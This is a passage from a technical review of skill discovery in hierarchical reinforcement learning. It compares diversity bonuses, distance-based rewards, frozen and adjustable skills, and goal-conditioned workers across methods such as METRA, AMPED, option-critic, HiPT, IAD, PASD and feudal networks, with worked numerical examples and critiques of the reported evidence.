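In the four-cell example, skill 1 trains first. Skill 2 has visited cells 1 and 3, so only cell 2 is rewarding for skill 1, which settles there. When skill 2 trains, cells 1 and 3 are both unfamiliar to skill 1 and equally rewarding. Skill 2 can keep its original route through both, in which case the two skills cover the whole grid. But it would get the same reward by staying in cell 1, so in this example the new reward allows full coverage but does not require it.

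The researchers trained ten skills in each of four mazes, including one with four rooms and one with nine. Recurrent training covered more of the mazes than DIAYN or DADS, while the mutual information between skill and position was about the same. The older methods usually failed to get through the bottlenecks. They did no better with a separate network for each skill, so shared layers were not the cause. DIAYN's training may therefore never reach the ideal division of one room per skill, even though its objective favours it.

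Recurrent training needs more experience because only one skill learns at a time, and it requires a fixed list of skills. Jiang and colleagues left tests with a manager to future work, so their maze results are evidence of better coverage but not of better task performance.

### Rewarding distance

Another approach is to reward skills for how far apart they take the agent. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) describes an early method of this kind, which trains skills to reach the most distant states they can. Its skills moved simulated robots further than DIAYN's did, though the paper acknowledges that measuring distance travelled favours its own method.

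Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, argue that mutual information leads to static skills because it has no notion of distance. KL divergence registers whether two skills visit different states, but not how different those states are. METRA measures distance by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It learns a map $\phi$ that gives every state a position in a small space, with the constraint that a single step in the environment moves the agent at most one unit in that space. Each skill $z$ is a direction in the space, and its reward is

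$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z$$

In a long corridor, $\phi$ could be the cell number, with two skills, $z = +1$ and $z = -1$. The first skill earns 1 for every step to the right. Over an episode, the positions in between cancel out, so the total reward is the distance from start to finish in the skill's direction. A skill that moves one cell and stops earns 1, while one that keeps going for 20 steps earns 20. With a discriminator-based reward, both could earn close to the maximum on nearly every step.

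Because the space has few dimensions, $\phi$ must leave out most details. It keeps the directions in which the agent can travel furthest, such as a robot's position on the floor, and tends to drop others, such as the exact pose of a leg. In tests on five movement and manipulation environments, METRA was the first method without a task reward to learn from camera images varied ways of moving for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The choice of distance is still a guess about what will matter for later tasks. It suits navigation well, but a task that depends on a small, precise movement might need the details that METRA drops.

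### Does mutual information suffice after all?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute the explanation for METRA's success. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They point out that METRA's algorithm enforces its constraint only on average, not at every step. If half of the steps don't change the position in the learned space, the others can move it by 1.41 units each, so distances in that space no longer have to match numbers of steps. They also show that METRA's method of learning $\phi$ is approximately equivalent to maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and moves.

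The way METRA trains its skills differs more. For a move that changes the position by $\Delta = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$, the mutual-information bound corresponds to the reward

$$\Delta^{\top} z - \log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{\Delta^{\top} z'}\big]$$

where $z'$ is a randomly drawn skill. METRA uses only the first term. In the corridor, with skills $+1$ and $-1$, a move of 1 unit in the right direction earns 0.57 under the full formula, and a move of 3 units earns 0.69, practically the ceiling of $\log 2$. With the first term alone, the rewards are 1 and 3. The second term therefore brings the ceiling back and discourages large moves. Zheng and colleagues call it an anti-exploration term, and describe METRA as mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

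They used this analysis to design a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which performed comparably to METRA on six continuous control tasks, in both exploration and later tasks. This supports their claim that METRA can be explained without its distance measure. The skills still need an extra incentive to explore, however, and both sides agree that the original discriminator reward, which only rewards skills for being distinguishable, is not enough.

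### When exploration and diversity conflict

If skills need both rewards, the agent has to combine them, and the two can conflict. Visiting new states often makes skills harder to tell apart, while keeping skills in separate parts of the state space limits exploration. In *AMPED*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) calculated, for each training sample, the update that would most improve exploration and the one that would most improve diversity. The two updates conflicted in 99.97% of cases for a walking robot and a four-legged robot, and in 78% for a robot arm.

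AMPED combines an exploration reward, which favours states that are far from recent ones or unfamiliar to a network, with a diversity reward, which favours states that resemble others from the same skill and differ from those of other skills. The updates from these rewards can conflict, so AMPED removes the conflicting part of one before adding them together. For example, if the diversity update is (1, 0) and the exploration update is (−0.5, 1), their sum is (0.5, 1), which loses half of the progress on diversity. Removing the −0.5 changes the exploration update to (0, 1) and the sum to (1, 1). AMPED chooses at random which update to adjust each time.

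Cho and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks with these three robots. They trained each agent for 2 million steps without a task reward and then for 100,000 steps with one, using ten random seeds. They then compared the averages of the middle half of the scores. AMPED scored 18% higher than BeCL, a method that mainly separates skills, and 21% and 35% higher than two methods that also combine exploration with diversity. APT, which only explores, came closest at 10% behind AMPED, so separating skills without enough exploration was worse than not separating them.

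This comparison had no trained manager. During the final 100,000 steps, the agents switched to a random skill every 50 steps, so the scores mostly measure how good a starting point the earlier training provided. Training all the skills on one task reward could also make them more alike again. The comparison left out METRA because it had not outperformed one of the combined methods on this benchmark in earlier work.

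In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues did train a manager, which they call a skill selector, and removed one component at a time. The table shows how the total return changed.

| Component removed | Walking robot | Four-legged robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration reward for unfamiliar states | −21.1% | −16.2% | +0.9% |
| Diversity reward | −5.7% | −2.4% | −16.5% |
| Conflict removal | −4.3% | −9.3% | −26.5% |
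| Trained manager | +0.5% | −6.2% | −4.5% |

For the two walking robots, exploration mattered far more than diversity. Removing conflicts helped most with the arm, where conflicts were least common, so the number of conflicts poorly predicts how much harm they do. The gain from a trained manager was small in every case. Many of these differences are within the spread between runs.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to want diverse skills. Suppose an agent has to find the skill whose visited states are most similar to those of a good policy for the task. If any two skills differ by at least $\delta$, and the best skill differs from the good policy by $\varepsilon$, the number of sample episodes that guarantees a reliable choice grows in proportion to

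$$\frac{1}{(\delta - 2\varepsilon)^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, raising $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts this number to a quarter. But the guarantee holds only if $\delta > 2\varepsilon$, so one of the skills must already be close to a good policy. The sample episodes must also come from that good policy, which an agent facing a sparse reward doesn't have yet.

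## Rewarding different actions while the task is being learned

DIAYN and similar methods usually train skills before the agent has a task, so the skills may be useless for that task. Other methods add a diversity bonus to the task reward and train the skills on both at once. The task reward should keep the skills useful while the bonus keeps them different. Most of these methods compare the actions that skills choose in the same state, not the states they reach.

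### A bonus inside option-critic

Kamat and Precup added such a bonus to option-critic. They argue that comparing skills by their actions makes sense if every skill can start anywhere and the agent may later face other tasks. A skill for leaping over hurdles is useful wherever there is a hurdle, so training should not tie it to one place. Comparing actions also works early in training, when the agent's network is still learning to represent states.

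For two skills, the bonus in state $s$ is the cross entropy of their action probabilities:

$$B(s) = -\sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi_2(a \mid s)$$

This equals the KL divergence between the skills plus the entropy of skill 1, so it does not measure difference alone. With two possible actions, left and right, the values in nats are:

| Skill 1, left–right | Skill 2, left–right | Bonus | KL divergence |
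|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90–10 | 90–10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90–10 | 10–90 | 2.08 | 1.76 |

Two identical skills that move at random earn twice as much as two identical skills that usually go left. Part of any benefit could therefore come from more random behaviour. (For simulated robots, whose actions are continuous, Kamat and Precup pass the action distribution through a softmax first, so the exact values differ.)

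The agent learns from a weighted average of the two rewards:

$$r' = (1-\tau)\,r + \tau\,B(s)$$

The weight $\tau$ was 0.2 for three simulated robots and 0.7 for a fourth, the half-cheetah. In a master's thesis with the same title as the joint paper, Kamat (2020) reports also dividing the bonus by five after rough tuning. One unit of bonus therefore counted as much as 0.05 units of task reward on the first three robots and 0.47 on the half-cheetah, about nine times as much. Needing this much adjustment makes the method harder to use on a new task.

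Kamat and Precup left the bonus out of the reward in every sparse-reward task because it might have outweighed the task reward. In Four Rooms, for example, a bonus of 0.69 on every step, at the smallest of these weights, adds up to about 2.8 for an agent that never reaches the goal, while reaching the goal is worth at most 0.8. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether the bonus prevents collapse when rewards are sparse.

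Giving the bonus as a reward does not directly make the skills more different within a state. The bonus depends on the skills' probabilities in that state, not on the action the agent takes, so every action there gets the same bonus. Adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the expected policy update unchanged. The bonus therefore affects learning only through later states, by making the agent more likely to go where its skills already differ.

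Even so, agents with the bonus learned faster and scored higher than plain option-critic on all four robots, averaged over 20 runs. The largest gain, almost 2,000 points according to Kamat's thesis, was on the half-cheetah. Option-critic's half-cheetah flipped over and slid on its back, while the one trained with the bonus almost always learned to run upright. Sliding is a poor habit to learn early because it limits the robot's speed and makes obstacles hard to cross.

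This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the bonus, because both agents had the same learning rate and the same kind of stopping rule. However, Kamat and Precup mention a second critic only for their own method, so the bonus may not be the only difference. On a two-legged walking robot, the bonus did not stop one skill from taking over, and performance fell late in training with and without the bonus.

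### Stopping where skills differ most

To keep both skills in use, Kamat and Precup replaced option-critic's stopping rule. The new rule ignores the task reward and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta_\omega(s)\,D(s)\big], \qquad D(s) = \frac{B(s)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the bonus over recently visited states. Suppose the bonus is 0.2 in four corridor cells and 1.2 at a junction. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so $D$ is −0.5 in each corridor cell and +2 at the junction. Skills become more likely to stop at the junction and less likely to stop in the corridor.

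Unlike option-critic's rule, this rule does not cut the weaker skill short, because $D$ is the same whichever skill is running. It also avoids termination collapse, because $D$ is negative in some states. But the rule only compares states with one another. If all the bonuses in the example were a thousand times smaller, $D$ would be unchanged, so even nearly identical skills would have states in which to stop.

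With the bonus and the new rule, agents scored up to 2,000 points more than option-critic on three of the robots. On a simulated humanoid, Kamat reports a lead of almost 2,500 points over option-critic, with or without the bonus, and about 800 over PPO, a standard single-level policy-gradient method. Learning was slower at first because the agent had to train two skills instead of one. Kamat calls the need for more experience the method's biggest shortcoming, and that need grew with the number of skills.

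Kamat and Precup also counted how many steps each skill controlled in each 2,048-step batch of experience. The new rule kept both skills in regular use on the robots, while plain option-critic mostly came to rely on one. The exception was the humanoid, where option-critic used its second skill more. Kamat thinks noise caused these switches, because the agent's performance remained poor.

This is good evidence that the full method reduces dominance, but it is less clear which part is responsible. On these robots, the agents with the new rule had a third of option-critic's learning rate, and no run used the new rule without the bonus. Kamat also credits an entropy bonus for the manager's varied choices, although the listed settings for these tasks include an entropy weight of 0.

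The sparse-reward experiments test the stopping rule separately from the bonus. In Miniworld, a set of 3D navigation tasks, the agent sees through a camera and earns a reward only at the goal. The new stopping rule beat option-critic in a T-shaped maze and on a pavement where stepping into the road ended the episode. Option-critic kept using both skills in these tasks, unlike in the robot tasks with frequent rewards. If sparse rewards caused one skill to dominate, one would expect the opposite, though the inputs, actions and entropy weights also differed between the two sets of tasks.

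The method adapted well when tasks changed, but these results do not isolate the bonus either:

| Task | Change during training | Weight of bonus | Result with the new stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | Goal moves | 0 | Recovers with almost 70 fewer steps than option-critic |
| T-shaped maze, continuous movement | The more visited of two goals disappears | 0 | Recovers more slowly than option-critic at first, then overtakes it |
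| Half-cheetah with hurdle | Hurdle becomes 0.8 metres higher | 0.6 | Keeps improving after the change, while option-critic stagnates |
| Hopping robot with slippery block | Block moves 0.5 metres | 0.4 | Regains balance better than option-critic |

Some of the clearest examples of specialised skills came from tasks without the bonus. In a single-room Miniworld task, one skill turned on the spot to look for the goal and the other walked towards it. In the maze, the agent switched skills in the corridor leading to the junction, then used a single skill to reach the chosen goal. These are individual sample runs, but they show that useful specialisation can appear without a reward for different actions.

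### Paying the manager or the skills

*A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (Loo, Gong and Meghjani, 2023) tests a related bonus in Overcooked, where distinct skills should help because different partners call for different responses. Its method, HiPT, trains an agent with partners of many styles and levels of ability. The agent's manager picks one of four to six skills, which then runs for a random number of steps between 20 and 40.

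The bonus for skill $z$ measures how far its actions are from the average over all the skills, weighted by the manager's probabilities:

$$b_z(s) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_z(\cdot \mid s)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid s)\,\pi_{z'}(\cdot \mid s)\Big)$$

HiPT pays this bonus to the manager, while the skills learn only from the task reward. Intrinsic Action Disentanglement (IAD), the method in Ahmad and colleagues' paper on action disentanglement, uses the same formula but pays the skills instead. The difference matters when one skill dominates. Suppose skill 1 goes left nine times in ten and skill 2 goes right nine times in ten. Their bonuses, in nats, are:

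| Use of skills 1 and 2 | Bonus for skill 1 | Bonus for skill 2 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.025 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.0003 | 1.69 | 0.017 |

As skill 1 takes over, the average behaviour becomes almost the same as skill 1's, so skill 1's bonus nearly vanishes and skill 2's becomes large. Under HiPT, the manager can collect skill 2's bonus by choosing skill 2 more often, which counteracts skill 1's dominance. Under IAD, the manager receives no bonus for choosing skill 2, and skill 2 collects its bonus only in the 1% of the time it runs.

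HiPT does not reward its skills for differing from one another. If the skills are identical, the manager's bonus is zero whichever one it chooses. Ahmad and colleagues argue that HiPT's skills can therefore collapse, though they do not measure whether this happens.

IAD is meant to fill this gap, but its published formulas have the same problem as Kamat and Precup's bonus. The running skill earns $b_z(s)$ whichever action it takes, so the bonus mainly favours states in which that skill is already distinctive. Paying for each action separately would avoid this:

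$$\ln \frac{\pi_z(a \mid s)}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid s)\,\pi_{z'}(a \mid s)}$$

If the skills are used equally often, skill 1 would then earn 0.59 for going left and −1.61 for going right. Its average reward is still 0.37, but the reward now favors going left.

Both methods reduce the weight of the bonus during training. HiPT lowers it from 1,000 to 1 and keeps the weight of the task reward at 1. An agent that scores 175 points in a 400-step game averages 0.44 per step, so a bonus of 0.37 would be about 840 times the task reward at the start and nearly equal to it at the end. IAD lowers the weight from 1 to 0.05, so the same bonus would be about 4% of the task reward at the end. The skills could become more alike again as the bonus shrinks, but neither paper tracks their similarity over training.

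### Removing the bonus from HiPT

Of the Overcooked methods discussed here, only HiPT comes with a test that removes the bonus. Loo and colleagues trained agents with and without it, then paired them with new AI partners and with a model that imitates recorded human play. The scores are average points per game, with 20 points for each soup:

| Kitchen | AI partners, with bonus | AI partners, without | Human model, with bonus | Human model, without |
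|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 174.7 | 174.6 | 157 | 155 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 266.9 | 255.6 | 267 | 238 |
| Coordination Ring | 128.5 | 106.3 | 149 | 130 |
| Counter Circuit | 106.5 | 55.0 | 48 | 21 |
| Forced Coordination | 75.6 | 80.4 | 51 | 36 |

The bonus helped in nine of the ten comparisons. It made almost no difference in Cramped Room, where partners' styles varied little, and roughly doubled the scores in Counter Circuit, where they varied more. We would expect this pattern if the bonus helps the agent respond to different partners. But Loo and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between training runs, how often the manager used each skill, or how different the skills became, so the gain could come from practicing the skills more evenly, with no increase in diversity.

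### A contrastive bonus

Partner-Aware Skill Discovery (PASD), the method in Ahmad and colleagues' partner-aware paper, compares states instead of actions. The agent plays several games at once, each with a different partner, and the algorithm cuts the games into stretches during which one skill runs. A network turns sampled states into vectors. The bonus is high when a state's vector resembles those from other stretches of the same skill and differs from those of other skills:

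$$r_{\text{int}}(s) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s^+ \in P} \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,\,s^+)/T}}{\sum_{s' \in P \cup N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,\,s')/T}}$$

Here $P$ contains the states from the same skill as $s$, $N$ contains those from other skills, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity of two vectors, and $T$ is a temperature. Suppose $P$ has one state, $N$ has three, and $T = 0.5$. If all four states are equally similar to $s$, the bonus is 0.25. If the state in $P$ has similarity 1 to $s$ and those in $N$ have similarity 0, the bonus is 0.71.

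The comparison across partners is meant to make each skill a consistent response to a type of partner. But the formula treats all partners alike, so it also rewards a skill for leading to similar states with very different partners. Skills match partners' styles only if the manager learns to choose them according to those styles.

PASD gives its bonus to both the manager and the skills. The bonus weight falls from 1 to 0.05, and the manager's weight on the task reward is 1 minus the bonus weight, so at first the manager learns from the bonus alone. The skills receive the full task reward throughout. Giving the manager the bonus may also help keep one skill from dominating. If $P$ contains every stretch of a skill, the bonus cannot exceed $1/|P|$, so a rarely used skill can receive a larger bonus per state than a common one.

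### Scores with new partners

Ahmad and colleagues compared their two methods with the same three alternatives. HiPT and DIAYN both have a manager and skills. The third, fictitious co-play (FCP), trains a single-level agent with a varied group of partners. Every agent trained for 10 million steps, and the hierarchical ones had six skills, or five in Forced Coordination. The scores are averages over new AI partners at three levels of ability:

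| Kitchen | FCP | DIAYN | HiPT | IAD | PASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 137.7 | 33.8 | 117.9 | 173.0 | 165.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 90.6 | 1.5 | 86.2 | 140.6 | 145.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 83.9 | 22.5 | 96.0 | 115.4 | 101.3 |
| Counter Circuit | 51.3 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Forced Coordination | 36.7 | 1.3 | 35.6 | 44.3 | 46.9 |

IAD and PASD beat all three alternatives in every kitchen, including with a model of human play. The single-level agent beat HiPT in four of the five kitchens, though by only about one point in Forced Coordination. With the human model, it beat HiPT in all five. A hierarchy with a diversity bonus was therefore not enough to beat a single-level agent in this comparison.

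Loo and colleagues had found the opposite, with HiPT ahead of FCP in all five kitchens. They trained their agents for a billion steps, 100 times as long as the other group did. Their HiPT scores are also higher than IAD's in every kitchen, by less than 2 points in Cramped Room and by 126 in Asymmetric Advantages. The two groups trained separate sets of partners, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the newer methods' lead may only reflect faster learning. A longer run would show whether it lasts.

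Neither paper by Ahmad and colleagues reports a run without the bonus, even in the appendices. Comparing IAD with HiPT does not isolate the bonus's effect, because IAD also learns when to stop its skills, while HiPT was designed with random durations. (IAD's printed loss may contain a misprint, since it makes skills more likely to stop after a better result than expected, the reverse of option-critic's rule.) The simplest test of the bonus would be to retrain IAD with the bonus weight set to zero.

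This test matters more because IAD and PASD score similarly. IAD leads in three kitchens with AI partners, and PASD leads in four with the human model. Neither is clearly better, although one compares actions and the other compares states. Both have learned stopping rules, the same network design and extra rewards for intermediate cooking steps, so some of the gain could come from these shared features.

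PASD's results are also evidence against attributing DIAYN's low scores to its use of states. Ahmad and colleagues argue that DIAYN's skills picked up irrelevant details of the kitchen. But DIAYN also learned its skills without the task reward, and the manager can do little with skills that don't help it cook.

Even a real gain in these scores might not mean that agents adapt to their partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) also trained agents on states they might encounter with unknown partners. They found that most failures with new partners came from unfamiliar states rather than difficulty coordinating, and concluded that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. A diversity bonus could therefore raise scores just by exposing the agent to more states, without giving it a separate skill for each kind of partner.

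### Scores with people

Loo and colleagues also tested HiPT with 72 people. On average, it scored 19 points more per game than FCP, and participants preferred it as a partner. These results support the whole method over a single-level agent, but the study did not test HiPT without its bonus.

In the study of IAD, 24 people played with both HiPT and IAD:

| Kitchen | HiPT | IAD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
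| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 46% |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 58% |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 75% |

The paper's text gives a range of 22% to 47%, which does not match these scores. A larger problem is that the study of PASD, which reports 19 participants, has ten average scores that are all identical to those in the table after rounding, with PASD in place of IAD. Two separate studies of different methods would be very unlikely to produce such a match, and neither paper explains it. Until the match is explained, these scores are weak evidence for either method.

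### When different actions are useful

IAD encourages skills to take different actions by rewarding the mutual information between skill and action in a given state. Eysenbach and colleagues designed DIAYN to minimise this quantity, so that skills have to differ in the states they lead to.

In Overcooked, skills can take different actions that have the same effect in many ways. While a soup cooks, one skill could stand still and another could keep pushing against the counter in front of it. If the agent uses both equally, each earns the maximum bonus for two skills, 0.69 nats per step, even though the kitchen stays the same. Such differences also reduce the task reward least while the agent is waiting. The bonus could therefore encourage the agent to wait more, especially early in training, when the bonus is weighted most heavily.

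There is some evidence that IAD's skills differ in more useful ways. In recorded games in Cramped Room, Ahmad and colleagues matched each skill to a distinct pattern of human movement and a consistent response by the agent. In Coordination Ring, the agent adjusted to people walking clockwise or anticlockwise. But these games were selected, and they were not compared with games played by an agent trained without the bonus. The paper mentions an analysis of how evenly the agent used its skills and how often it switched in its conclusion, but does not include the results.

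A more direct test would keep the trained skills fixed and override the manager, forcing the agent to use one skill for the whole game. Researchers could test every skill this way with both clockwise and anticlockwise partners. If different skills score best with different partners, the differences between the skills are useful. If one skill scores best with every partner, or all the skills score about the same, the bonus has produced different actions without making it useful to switch skills when the partner changes.

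## Changing where skills come from and who gets to practise

With a diversity bonus, the manager and its skills usually still learn together on one task, from whatever experience the manager's choices produce. Other methods train the skills before the manager, give each skill its own goal, train on many tasks, or share practice more widely among the skills.

### Training the skills first

In *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Duan and Abbeel (2017) first trained six skills for a simulated swimming robot in an empty space, with a reward for speed in any direction. They then froze the skills and trained a new manager for each task. Many behaviours can earn the speed reward about equally well, so the reward puts little pressure on skills that drift apart by chance to converge again.

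The skills shared one network, which received the skill's number as an extra input. Each training episode used one skill, picked at random, so all six got the same amount of practice. The researchers also added a bonus similar to the discriminator reward, but calculated it by counting visits and multiplied it by a small weight. If skill 1 makes 8 of the 10 visits to a patch of floor, its bonus there before weighting is log 0.8, or −0.22. A skill that makes the other two gets log 0.2, or −1.61.

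Appending the skill's number to the network's other inputs rarely produced distinct skills. But when each skill had its own first-layer weights, 80% of the networks learned to swim at least forwards and backwards, and a larger bonus raised this to 100%. This is more direct evidence than Hyun and colleagues' comparison that shared layers make skills similar, because here the task and the robot stayed the same.

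Once the skills are frozen, the task reward cannot make them more alike, and a favoured skill cannot improve through extra practice. The manager may still end up using only one skill, but the others stay as good as they were and remain available for the next task.

Frozen skills also helped with sparse rewards. A robot making random movements for a million steps stayed within two units of its starting point in each direction, too close to reach the goal in most of the mazes. An untrained manager that switched between the frozen skills every 500 steps covered a much larger area. Managers then learned to solve mazes with a reward only at the goal. The bonus for distinct skills did not always help in the mazes, where a robot could turn by swimming against a wall. It helped more when the robot had to collect some balls and avoid others, which required finer steering.

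The method fails when the first stage doesn't produce a skill that the task needs. In tests with a longer, snake-like robot, one of five pretrained networks was weak at moving backwards. One maze required that movement, and managers using this network never learned to solve it. The method also failed with a four-legged robot, which learned distinct ways of walking but fell over when it switched between them, because each skill started from a posture that it had not encountered in training. In the five runs that Florensa and colleagues show, the robot fell before its sixth switch.

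Choosing the first-stage reward also means guessing what later tasks will require. In tests on two-legged robots, *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) found that tasks such as jumping hurdles, climbing stairs and ducking under bars favoured different pretrained skills. Skills that only move the whole body speed up exploration but give the manager little control over a foot, while skills that control every part of the body leave the manager with a harder search. The paper therefore trains a skill for every non-empty combination of five features, such as forward position and torso angle, which gives $2^5 - 1 = 31$ skills. The manager then picks both the features to control and their target values.

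### Adjusting skills without erasing them

Freezing a set of skills, even a good one, limits the agent to $V^*_\Omega$, the best value any manager can achieve with those skills, however long it trains.

*Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the HiPPO method, shows the drawback of freezing skills. It took six skills trained to move fast and used them in a collecting task that penalised speed. Agents with frozen and adjustable skills learned equally fast at first, but those with adjustable skills finished with higher scores. However, unrestricted adjustment brings back the problem of skill collapse, because all the skills then learn from the same task reward.

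Hao, Weaver and colleagues (2024), in *Skill-Critic*, adjust the skills but penalise them for moving too far from where they started. They first train a network on recorded demonstrations. It compresses short sequences of actions into a code $z$ and learns to turn each code back into actions. Each code is a skill, so the manager chooses from a continuous range instead of a short list. When the agent starts on the new task, the skills maximise

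$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t,z_t)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_t,z_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $\pi$ is the skill's current policy and $p$ is the policy it learned from the demonstrations, with some randomness added. The algorithm adjusts the weight $\alpha$ to keep the average divergence near a chosen target. A similar penalty keeps the manager's choices close to those in the demonstrations.

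The penalty can keep skills distinct because it holds each one near a different starting policy. Suppose that in one state, skill 1 starts out going left 90% of the time and skill 2 goes right 90% of the time. If both moved to an even split, each would diverge from its starting policy by 0.51 nats. If the limit in that state is 0.1 nats, skill 1 must still go left at least 74% of the time, and skill 2 at most 26%. But the method limits only the average divergence, so two skills could become identical in a few important states and stay close to their starting policies elsewhere. The penalty also preserves any similarity between skills that were alike after the first stage.

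Hao and colleagues tested the method on one corner of a track in the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. The demonstrations came from the game's own driver at low speed, and the agent earned reward only after passing a finish point.

| Driver | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| Frozen skills, trained manager | 36.4 s |
| Frozen skills plus a learned correction | 29.9 s |
| Skill-Critic | 27.2 s |
| Game's own driver at full speed | 26.1 s |
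| Single-level agent | 56.8 s |

Skill-Critic also addresses the weak signal that skills get from distant, sparse rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth 0.00004 of its full value. The manager discounts once per skill, so if each skill lasts 10 steps, the same reward is worth 0.37 of its full value to the manager. Skill-Critic uses the manager's estimate to value the state in which a skill ends, which passes some of this stronger signal down to the skills. When Hao and colleagues removed this link in a maze task, the agent eventually stopped finding the goal.

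The method depends on a well-chosen constraint. In another maze, a tight constraint prevented the skills from improving, while a loose one let the agent forget them. In the maze and robot-arm tasks, the manager also had to train alone first to make its value estimates reliable. Hao and colleagues aimed to improve skills, not to prevent collapse. They judge the method by its performance, so their results show that adjusted skills can outperform frozen ones, but not how distinct the skills remain.

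### Giving skills their own goals

Another way to separate skills is to reward them for different results. Klissarov and colleagues trace this approach to "feudal" reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993. The manager sets a goal and learns from the task reward, while a lower-level policy, the "worker", learns to achieve the goal. The worker is usually a single network that acts as a different skill for each goal.

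Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use directions as goals. A network summarises what the agent observes as a vector $s_t$, and the manager outputs a direction $g_t$ in that space. The worker's intrinsic reward compares the agent's recent movement with the directions that the manager set:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

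The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The horizon $c$ was 10 steps in the experiments.

If the vector $s_t$ were the agent's position on a map, steady movement east would earn 1 under the goal "east", 0 under "north" and −1 under "west". The same behaviour cannot score well under all three goals, so the worker has to behave differently for each. The reward also depends on what each action achieves, whereas the published bonuses for different actions were the same for every action in a state.

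The manager learns from the direction in which the agent actually moved. If $A_t$ is the manager's advantage, its update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t\,\nabla_\theta \cos\big(s_{t+c}-s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big)$$

After a better result than expected, the manager's goal turns towards the direction the agent took. After a worse one, it turns away.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must avoid deadly traps to collect a key before it earns any reward. The feudal agent learned to clear the first room in under 200 million steps, while a single-level agent with a memory took more than 300 million. The feudal agent went on to score up to 2,600 points. These results average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so they reflect each method's potential more than its typical performance. The feudal manager also had a longer planning horizon, with a discount factor of 0.999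 instead of 0.99.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also found some direct evidence that goals produced different behaviours. They recorded goals during the submarine game Seaquest, then gave the worker one of them for a whole episode. The submarine stayed in different parts of the screen under different goals, and one goal made it swim up for air. As with the Overcooked agents, overriding the manager is a more direct test than watching ordinary play. But the paper shows only a few examples, and these skills didn't improve the score much, with a single-level agent doing best in Seaquest.

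### How goals lose their meaning

A worker could learn to ignore the manager's goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues made this difficult by designing the network to multiply the worker's action preferences by a transformed version of the goal. The transformation has no constant term, so the network cannot replace every goal with the same fixed signal. But if the manager always sets nearly the same goal, the worker still practises only one behaviour, so the feudal agent occasionally uses a random goal.

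The worker also learns from the task reward, which can outweigh the intrinsic reward for following the manager's goal. Suppose the goal is "north", but moving east earns 0.05 more task reward, while moving north earns 1 more intrinsic reward. With an intrinsic weight of 0.1, the worker should follow the goal, but with a weight of 0.01, it should go east whatever the goal is. Training the worker without the task reward avoids this conflict, but it lowered the scores in the paper's tests.

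The manager's update can hide such a failure. If the worker always goes east and this turns out well, the manager learns to set "east" as the goal. The movement then matches the goal perfectly, so the intrinsic reward is high even though the worker has only one behaviour. High intrinsic reward therefore does not show that the goals control anything.

Goals can also lose their meaning if the manager learns them through the worker's updates and there is no separate reward for reaching them. They become internal signals that need not correspond to any direction. An agent trained this way did much worse than one trained with the full method.

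HIRO, a method from 2018, sets goals in terms of the agent's observed state, such as a change in its position. A simple reward for reaching a target $g$ is the reduction in distance, as in *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration*:

$$r = \|s - g\| - \|s' - g\|$$

If one target is five cells east and another is five cells west, a step east earns +1 under the first and −1 under the second. These rewards separate the two skills only if the state includes the agent's position. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* tested HIRO on a four-legged robot that sensed its own joints and the distances to nearby objects, but not its location. HIRO performed poorly, and giving it the robot's true coordinates was critical to its success. Without coordinates, a manager can set a goal of reaching a different pose but not a different place. Designers of goal-based methods therefore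 have to choose what the goals describe, instead of working out how to keep skills distinct.

### Training on many tasks

A single fixed task often needs only one behaviour, but a varied set of tasks may need several. Meta-Learning Shared Hierarchies (MLSH), which Frans and colleagues introduced in 2018, repeatedly draws a new task from such a set. The skills carry over between tasks, while the manager starts afresh on each one. The manager learns alone at first, and then it and the skills learn together.

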